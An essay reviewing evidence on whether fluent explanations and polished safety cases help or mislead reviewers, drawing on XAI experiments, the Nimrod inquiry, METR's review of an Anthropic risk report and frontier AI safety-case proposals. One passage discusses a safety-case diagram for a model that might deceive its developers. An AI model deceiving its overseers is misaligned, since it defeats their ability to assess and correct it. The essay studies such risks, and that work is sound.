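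The judges did several tasks with and without the narratives. They could see the SHAP values either way:

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, run again to compare real and irrelevant narratives | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
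| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept forecasts based on normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Reject forecasts based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with narratives in three of the first four rows, but none of the four differences is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues reasonably conclude that they could detect no benefit, though their estimates are uncertain enough that a modest benefit is possible.

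The last row matters most for certification. The researchers corrupted the data by lowering the household's recorded past consumption in the cold season and raising it in the warm season. The forecasting model used this implausible data, and the narrative described how it reached its forecast. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. They also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts with a narrative, so, like the human participants, they mostly just agreed more often.

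The researchers describe these narratives as faithful to the SHAP values, so a certifier who checked only for that faithfulness would have passed them. The fault was in the data, and a coherent account of how the model used it made the fault harder to see.

In the study in the second row, the judges sometimes read a narrative about the wrong week. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the mere presence of text raised confidence, but the increases are tiny, and the one for wrong narratives narrowly missed statistical significance.

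They think the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for people, who are typically more easily swayed by fluent text, but they acknowledge that this is a guess. A homeowner who remembers last January's heating bill might do much better than either language model.

### What people gained from XAIstories

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, reported much more encouraging results. It used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into stories, called XAIstories. In one survey, 66 lay people judged the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. They read a story and answered yes or no to whether it was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They never saw any SHAP output, although Marusich and colleagues cite the figure as a comparison with it.

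A story can be convincing and still contain mistakes. One published example describes a loan applicant as living in his own house, although the table above it lists him as renting.

Another survey did compare the two formats. Its 68 participants answered four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot:

| Question | With story | With SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
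| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The first probably overstates the stories' advantage, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, and people answered the question by picking a summary. The second is better evidence that people understood the model.

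These results are compatible with those of 2026, because understanding a model's decision is different from knowing whether it is right. Suppose a story explains that a model rejected a loan applicant because his account was overdrawn. The reader now knows what the model relied on and can predict that a higher balance would help. But the story doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A bank clerk would need other information to catch a mistake, such as that the overdraft was the bank's own error.

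Explanations probably help most when the stated reason looks wrong to the reader, as with the classifier that recognised horses by the notes on the photographs. But an explanation can make a wrong answer more believable if the reason looks fine, as seems to have happened with the corrupted electricity data.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers knew about these problems before language models could write good explanations. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues argued that people can respond "mindlessly" to a justification that contains no information, such as "The detector is reliable because it performs reliably." Lukassen and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which users found empty explanations of AI systems as satisfying as useful ones. Their own test with irrelevant narratives weakly supports the same conclusion. Satisfaction with an explanation also poorly predicts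 what people would then decide.

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong AI recommendations and did not improve how well the person and AI performed together. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues broadly extends this result to narratives.

Other studies have qualified it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured separately how well people used the AI's right answers and how well they relied on themselves when the AI was wrong. Explanations that included examples helped people use right answers but made them worse at rejecting wrong ones. The same explanation could therefore raise or lower a person's overall accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right.

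*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that many experiments have also found that explanations improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite one, run at an art festival, in which explanations helped people with a mushroom-picking task. Perhaps the explanations helped because people could check them. Someone who reads that a mushroom has a ring on its stem can look at the mushroom to see whether it does.

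### Fluency, anchoring and less checking

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people agree more with advice that comes with an explanation. One is that people may take fluent writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which readers tended to believe long explanations that seemed plausible, without closely examining their accuracy or logic. The effect of GPT-4o's neutral text would fit this, but Marusich and colleagues did not compare that text with a clumsy one that made the same points, so they cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of content.

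Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a suggested answer. In most of these experiments, people see the AI's conclusion before they give their own. A safety case also presents the conclusion first, since the top box of a GSN diagram contains the claim that the system is safe.

Anchoring may not be enough to explain how strongly people defer to AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. People became more confident even when the advice contradicted their tentative beliefs. With other kinds of advice, people typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's view. The researchers suggest that fluent answers may make people stop deliberating too early. Rewarding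 accuracy reduced the effect somewhat.

This could matter a great deal in certification, where "I don't know" is often the right answer. An assessor who admits to not knowing can ask for more test flights.

People may also check less once they have an explanation, as participants did in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI, and did worse. Sources can help if people use them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises a study in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped people reject the wrong ones. Explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This is worrying because asking questions is a large part of an assessor's job.

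### Authors who set out to prove safety

The engineers who write a safety case can mislead themselves before anyone else reads it. One way is through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, also warns against examining unwelcome evidence critically while accepting welcome evidence without scrutiny.

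On the runway project, for example, the detector might miss the runway on one of the 30 flights in July. The engineers investigate, find a loose camera cable and drop that flight from the results. Nobody inspects the cable on the 29 flights that went well. The engineers fly one more test to replace the dropped flight, and the safety case reports 30 flights without a miss. Everyone involved may have acted honestly, but including the failure would have raised the upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%.

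The working group thinks official definitions encourage this. The UK's Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as an argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that an air system is safe. An engineer who reads this will naturally look for reasons the system is safe. The UK's nuclear regulator instead asks for a description of the risks and the measures that control them. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, complained that safety cases tend to give customers and designers the answer they want.

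Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, described an experiment on whether the notation people use for a safety argument influences the argument's structure. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias because, he argues, an analyst who uses GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The later paper gives no figures, and "some evidence" is a cautious phrase, so it doesn't establish that GSN makes safety cases much worse. The experiment also concerned how people construct arguments, and a notation that biases the writer could still help the reader find mistakes.

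Hobbs's employer, BlackBerry QNX, makes an operating system that it certifies for use in cars. The six safety cases it prepared for the system between 2010 and 2016 all satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe and then tried to eliminate each argument. This uncovered more than 20 problems that earlier work had missed.

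One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run on every change to the code. In earlier years, the safety team asked the programmers whether they were following the process, and they said yes. In 2018 the team instead asked whether they could think of a time when someone had not followed it. Some programmers said that people did not always republish the results after revising a change, and that this had bothered them for some time.

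This is a company's account of its own work, without a comparison group, and any fresh look at an old product might have found something. But the engineers still used GSN in 2018, which suggests that the question they were trying to answer mattered more than the notation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly argues that better safety cases do not require new notations. It attributes confirmation bias partly to companies treating the safety case as paperwork and writing it after building the system.

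Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has proposed that certification should focus on trying to show that a system is unsafe. The SCSC working group worries that this would replace a positive bias with a negative one, and recommends arguing both sides. For a certification authority, approving an unsafe system is worse than rejecting a safe one, so a little negative bias may be acceptable.

### Few experiments on reviewers

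There is much less evidence about the people who review safety cases. No published experiment appears to have given assessors plain and more convincing versions of the same flawed case and counted the flaws they missed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible, but point out that nobody has established how effective most other safety activities are either.

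The closest study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, is small. Two members of the team, who both knew at least the basics of logical fallacies, independently looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. In the case for flying aircraft closer together over Europe, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same. This exaggerates their disagreement, because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring. Both considered the case for a Swiss nuclear waste store the most compelling of the three. One found no fallacies in it, while the other found two that the team accepted.

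In the third case, about European air traffic management as a whole, the two reviewers found 10 and 8 fallacies, with 4 in common. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer's 8 were also 40% of all the fallacies, there were about 20. Together the two found 14, so they missed about 6. The true number could well be higher, because fallacies that are easy for one reviewer to spot are usually easy for the other too.

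The people looking for bad reasoning here expected to find some, and the texts they read were between two and 22 pages long. Working assessors often have hundreds of pages to read. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) says that reviewers of large safety cases may have to extract the argument from the documents themselves, and may end up reviewing the presentation rather than the reasoning. This claim comes from earlier guidance, not an experiment, but anyone who has reviewed a very long document will probably find it believable.

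In his account of QNX's experience, Hobbs writes that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he gives as examples, but did not.

### From single predictions to whole safety cases

Applying the percentages from these experiments to assessors would be a mistake. Most of Marusich and colleagues' participants finished within 20 minutes. They were paid $5, could not investigate anything beyond the table on the screen, and had to choose one of two answers. An assessor may have weeks, can ask for the flight logs, and can refuse to decide until better evidence arrives.

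The lay participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice when the AI was unreliable. Assessors rarely get such feedback, which makes their job harder in this respect.

Experts may be harder to convince, at least in their own field. Martens and colleagues showed XAIstories to 36 data scientists, who judged the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases, compared with 93.2% for lay people. Only 38.9% of the data scientists said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, and five complained that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. But the data scientists also saw the SHAP values, so their caution may have come from the extra information as much as from their training.

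A pilot on a review panel is an expert on crosswinds but often a layperson on statistical bounds, so the results for lay readers are most likely to apply to the parts of a safety case that the pilot cannot judge. The pilot may even accept those parts because the pages about flying are good.

The general finding that people can agree more without judging better probably applies to assessors too, because nothing in their training obviously prevents it. Only an experiment with real assessors could show how large the effect is. If 60% of assessors would find a planted flaw in a plain safety case but only 40% would find it in a polished one, researchers would need about 95 assessors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. That many may be hard to recruit, since the interview study of safety-case practitioners invited 45 people and only nine took part.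 Planting several flaws in each case would reduce the number needed, as long as finding one flaw did not lead assessors to the next.

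## What exposes a weak safety argument?

Nobody has measured how many flaws assessors miss, so much of the evidence comes from inquiries into accidents. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft is especially useful because Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led it, established what the safety case claimed, what the aircraft was really like and who had signed off the claims.

### What the Nimrod safety case claimed

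*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts the loss of Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

The fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and leaked into a bay containing a very hot pipe. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK military's manual on aircraft safety cases, says it is at least as likely as not that no part failed. The valve released fuel and the pipe carried hot air, as their designers had intended. Each part could therefore have passed every test when tested on its own.

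A safety case was supposed to catch this kind of danger, and British military regulations had required one since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case they finished in 2005 was wrong about the bay in at least four ways:

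| Claim in the safety case | The real aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The bay had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither | Anyone who inspected the bay |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely in flight, for extra air conditioning | The crews |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition | Maintenance engineers |
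| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight | Anyone with the maintenance records |

The last claim could hardly have survived a pocket calculator. If the rate applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would imply 30 million flying hours, or about 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. (A rate for each separate coupling would be less absurd, but *MASSC Issue 3* still judges the figure far too optimistic.)

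The conclusion of the Nimrod safety case followed from its premises. A disastrous fire in a bay is unlikely if the bay has a fire suppression system and its only hot pipe is insulated and off during flight. But the premises were false, and the people who knew this had no part in writing the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

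The false claims may also have discouraged further checking. *MASSC Issue 3* points out that an engineer who believes a fire suppression system is there has less reason to think hard about fire.

### Why the reviewers signed it off

Much of the weakness was visible in the documents. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard from the hot pipe had both labels. A reviewer who checked ten hazards at random would have had only about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of finding none open.

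Nobody with the power to object seems to have done this. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the inquiry, calls the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later classified the hazard from the hot pipe as "Tolerable".

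In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Slides show only the hazards the presenter chose to include, so the audience would have had to ask about the rest.

He traces the reviewers' attitude to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is real evidence, but the aircraft had changed substantially over that time. Engineers fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the system it served in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the full combination had been flying for only about 12 years. The military had also begun to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

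Some of these problems had already come up in an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, whose findings Haddon-Cave quotes. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the military write them in-house, keep them short and give crews and maintenance engineers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

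### Should authorities certify on an argument at all?

Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always construct an argument that a system is safe, and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. Because of this and confirmation bias, she thinks authorities should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that most of the ones she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect.

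She also states that the Nimrod investigation mainly blamed the use of safety cases for the accident, which goes further than Haddon-Cave did. He blamed a badly made safety case and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The safety case was also only one of seven steps in his account of the accident, along with poor design, earlier leaks that nobody took seriously and funding cuts. Still, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* is right that many of the problems she identifies resemble those he found.

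Leveson's (2011) criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* is aimed at the "safety case", a term she reserves for an argument for why a system is safe. She uses "assurance case" for the general idea. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised the Nimrod inquiry that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. Such a document might avoid much of her criticism if its writers were as keen to find uncontrolled risks as controlled ones.

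In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) replied to the point about bias by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, "DERs" in civil aviation don't suffer from it badly. DERs are engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve technical data on its behalf. The question is a good one, but Ladkin assumes that they don't suffer badly from bias. They may also be less exposed to it because they check data against requirements that somebody else wrote.

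Another objection to safety arguments is that they can lead to what MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes as a "Paperwork Culture," in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Assessing this objection would require knowing what the same engineers would have achieved if they had spent that time on other work.

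Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, agree that the evidence for safety cases is poor. The literature consists mostly of reviews, interviews and detailed anecdotes about big projects. They reject the claims that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development and that weak evidence means safety cases have no value. Since a safety case always takes money and attention, they think researchers should ask whether it works better than the alternatives, and how.

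As an example, they outline a study of aircraft software with three approaches:

- a safety case in the form of a GSN diagram
- a detailed log showing that every hazard has a low or tolerable risk
- the usual documents under DO-178C.

Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well the engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident. They would then count the safety events the software caused over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest comparing a familiar wheel-braking system with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. A clearer argument might make little difference to the brakes but prevent accidents with the new system. Too much formality could do harm by making it harder for different specialists to talk to each other.

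The five-year count of safety events would be the weakest part. Suppose systems developed with one approach average two events in five years, and systems developed with another average one. If the events occur independently, researchers would need about 24 systems for each approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few manufacturers would develop the same software twice, so they expect observational case studies to be more practical. Those studies could show, for instance, whether designers change anything when a safety case reveals a contradiction, or only if they respect the person who found it.

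### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

The Nimrod accident exposed a safety case with a false conclusion. If a weak argument's conclusion happens to be true, no accident exposes the flaws, and the argument can easily become the model for the next safety case.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such a case in May 2026 when it reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about use of the model.

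METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

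One missing answer can matter a lot in a small survey. In an invented example, a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do their job and reports that all 20 said no. If they were a random sample, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all employees would say yes. If one of the 20 never answered and would have said yes, that limit would rise to about 22%. Either way, the survey measures only what employees believe, and they could all be wrong.

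METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The lack of public reports is a little like the Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying, since it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem. But METR stated which evidence it was relying on and that the report did not contain it, so readers could judge that evidence for themselves.

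A certification authority that had to decide in February would not have had the later evidence. By METR's account, it should probably have refused to accept the conclusion, even though the conclusion now looks correct.

METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated one covers changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends the original, which lets outsiders see how good the argument was before anyone corrected it. METR's access to evidence is harder for outsiders to judge, because they have to trust its account of the non-public material it used. Anthropic shared some of that material for this review, and METR had received some for a previous one.

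### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find more basic weaknesses in published proposals for frontier AI safety cases. In one, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. The warrant is missing again, even though the proposal uses a diagram that was supposed to make it hard to leave out.

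Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the AI proposals for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. In many of the AI proposals, the argument is instead that a model is safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to cover the whole life of the system, including the choice of training data and the harms that developers considered before they started.

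The Nimrod safety case supports their point, because it was also an attempt to justify a finished product. McDermid and Kelly warned that it is counterproductive to reconstruct, years later, the safety case that engineers should have written during development. But AI developers often can't predict what a general-purpose model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they have to write some of the argument late. They can at least record their earlier decisions while they still remember the reasons.

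Feakins and colleagues also question how developers choose which hazards to include. One proposal defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes hazardous only when the expected damage passes that threshold, and who decides. A developer could present a flawless argument about catastrophes and leave out all harms just below the threshold.

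Feakins and colleagues give their own example, a GSN diagram for a model that might deceive its developers or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The diagram divides the controls between development, release and later use. But the evidence at the bottom comes from existing AI safety research, not from a particular model, so the diagram illustrates a structure without showing that any system is safe.

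The critique compares the AI proposals with established practice, not with results. It is therefore convincing about how far AI developers have departed from the methods they cite, but it can't show that following those methods more closely would prevent accidents. Habli also co-wrote the paper that calls the evidence for safety cases weak. Haddon-Cave's "risk cases" are a small example of how unsettled these methods are. One of the AI proposals recommends reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, while Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and others had considered risk cases and rejected them.

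### Looking for reasons the system is unsafe

A developer or an assessor can deliberately look for defeaters. The best-documented result of such a search is still the list of more than 20 problems at QNX.

Leveson reports that her team assessed a new US missile defence system for ways it might launch a missile by accident, and found so many that the Department of Defense had to delay deployment and testing for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended, as may have happened on the Nimrod, so an engineer who asks only what happens when a part breaks would miss these cases. Her method, STPA, starts from a map of which parts of a system control which others and looks for ways the control could go wrong.

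This is impressive, but Leveson invented the method, and she doesn't report how many of the scenarios turned out to be realistic. Like QNX, she didn't compare her team with a similar one that spent the same time on an ordinary review.

The search also needs someone willing to annoy the others. Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry of Defence rewarded conformity, and he recommends having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room who asks things like "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?". On the runway project, that person might ask to see the flight that the engineers dropped because of a loose cable.

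### Checking the data

A reviewer would have found three of the four claims about the Nimrod's bay to be false by looking at an aircraft or asking a pilot, and the fourth by checking the maintenance records. For a reviewer with limited time, it is probably better to check a few important claims against evidence outside the safety argument than to read every page for consistency.

The same applies to summaries of data. Someone who sees only "20 out of 20 said no" cannot notice a missing answer. An assessor of the runway detector should be able to open the flight logs, recount the misses and choose which flights to examine.

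Access achieves nothing unless reviewers use it. QinetiQ was the official adviser on reports that its representatives didn't read. Access can also be too narrow. If BAE Systems had given a diligent reviewer every document behind the safety case but no contact with the crews, the reviewer might still have believed that the pipe was off in flight.

These lessons come from particular cases. No experiment has given one group of reviewers the underlying data and another group only the argument, then compared how many flaws each found in a real safety case.

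### Language models as reviewers

Language models could do some of the searching, since they can read hundreds of pages and list possible defeaters for every step at little cost. *LLMs as Judges* tested several older models on reviewing GSN safety cases. Most did relatively well, but people still had to refine the reviews.

Other experiments, with older models, suggest that a model can fail to separate serious doubts from trivial ones. The GPT-4o-mini panel gave nearly all the doubts about the cyberattack argument similar probabilities, which would hardly help a developer decide which to investigate first. Good prose can also make models, as well as people, less critical, as it seems to have done with the corrupted electricity forecasts.

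False alarms could also waste a lot of effort. Suppose a safety case has 400 steps, of which 8 are faulty. A model flags 6 of the faulty steps, but also flags 10% of the 392 sound ones, which is about 39. An engineer would then have 45 doubts to investigate, of which only 6 would be real. That may still be worthwhile if each takes an hour, but less so if each requires another test flight, or if the engineer loses interest after the first 20 and starts dismissing them.

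Current models are much more capable and may well do better at these tasks. But no model could tell from the Nimrod documents alone that the fire suppression system did not exist. A model that also had the maintenance records could compare the claimed leak rate with the real one in seconds, which seems a more promising use than asking it whether an argument is convincing. An assessor should also be wary if the same model wrote the safety case, because it may miss the same problems when it reviews it.

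### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose checking the understanding of the person who makes the decision. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. That no longer follows when deadlines are tight and AI can generate a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

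Their method, published in August 2026, has two parts. The first is an "understanding basis", which builds on Assurance 2.0 and justifies the explanation of the system and the decision. It has to show that the argument is coherent, that it rests on facts and that any disagreement with outside sources has an explanation. The Nimrod safety case might have passed the first check, but its leak rate would have failed the other two.

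The understanding basis must also identify "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. For the runway detector, one might be the assumption that the 30 test flights were independent. They shared a month's weather and perhaps a pilot, so they were not fully independent, and the company would have to explain why the error is too small to affect the decision.

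The second part is a "personal understanding statement". In it, the decision-maker claims to understand the matter well enough to decide, supports the claim with evidence and lists what he or she does not understand and whether that matters. The statement covers four things: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself and the choice of how to frame that decision. For each of them, the decision-maker has to show five capabilities. An official deciding whether to certify the runway detector might show them like this (the examples are invented):

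- Explain: say in plain words why the company counts 30 flights and not 3,000 images.
- Reason: work out what happens to the claim if two of the 12 airports resurface their runways.
- Predict: say how the detector will probably behave in a strong crosswind before seeing the test result.
- Challenge: find the weakest step in the argument.
- Revise: change the decision, or the conditions on the certificate, when a pilot reports a miss in August.

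An official who had memorised the company's summary might answer the first of these questions. The others would be harder, because the answers aren't in the summary.

One way to test whether a decision-maker can challenge a safety case is to plant an error in it. An examiner alters a detail in a copy, such as a leak rate or a test date, or deletes a hazard, and sees whether the decision-maker notices. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) similarly imagined slightly changing a safety case, and wondered how reliably a human reviewer could evaluate such a large argument.

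One planted error would be a poor test, because a reviewer who notices only half of such errors would pass half the time. With five, that reviewer would find them all only about 3% of the time. Planted errors could also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 genuine ones, the detection rate is about 80%, so there were probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15 genuine errors, of which 3 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but a hazard that nobody on the project has thought of is harder to plant and to spot than a wrong date.

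Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on two cases. One was an invented robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The other was the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. They report that they could apply the method, and that working out what they had to understand led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They assessed their own method and had no comparison group.

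They also designed tests for all five capabilities and all four subjects, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass make better decisions than people who fail. The personal statement has a weakness too, since it is another argument by someone who wants it to succeed. An independent examiner would have to set and mark the tests.

It may also be unclear who should make decisions about a complicated system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect the understanding needed for the most critical decisions to be spread across several people and documents. An aviation official may have to rely on a statistician for the failure rate and on a pilot for the crosswinds, and should at least know which questions to ask each of them.

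This is why the method's separate test of the system in its surroundings matters. An official who had studied the Nimrod safety case closely could have explained it well and still believed that the bay had a fire suppression system.
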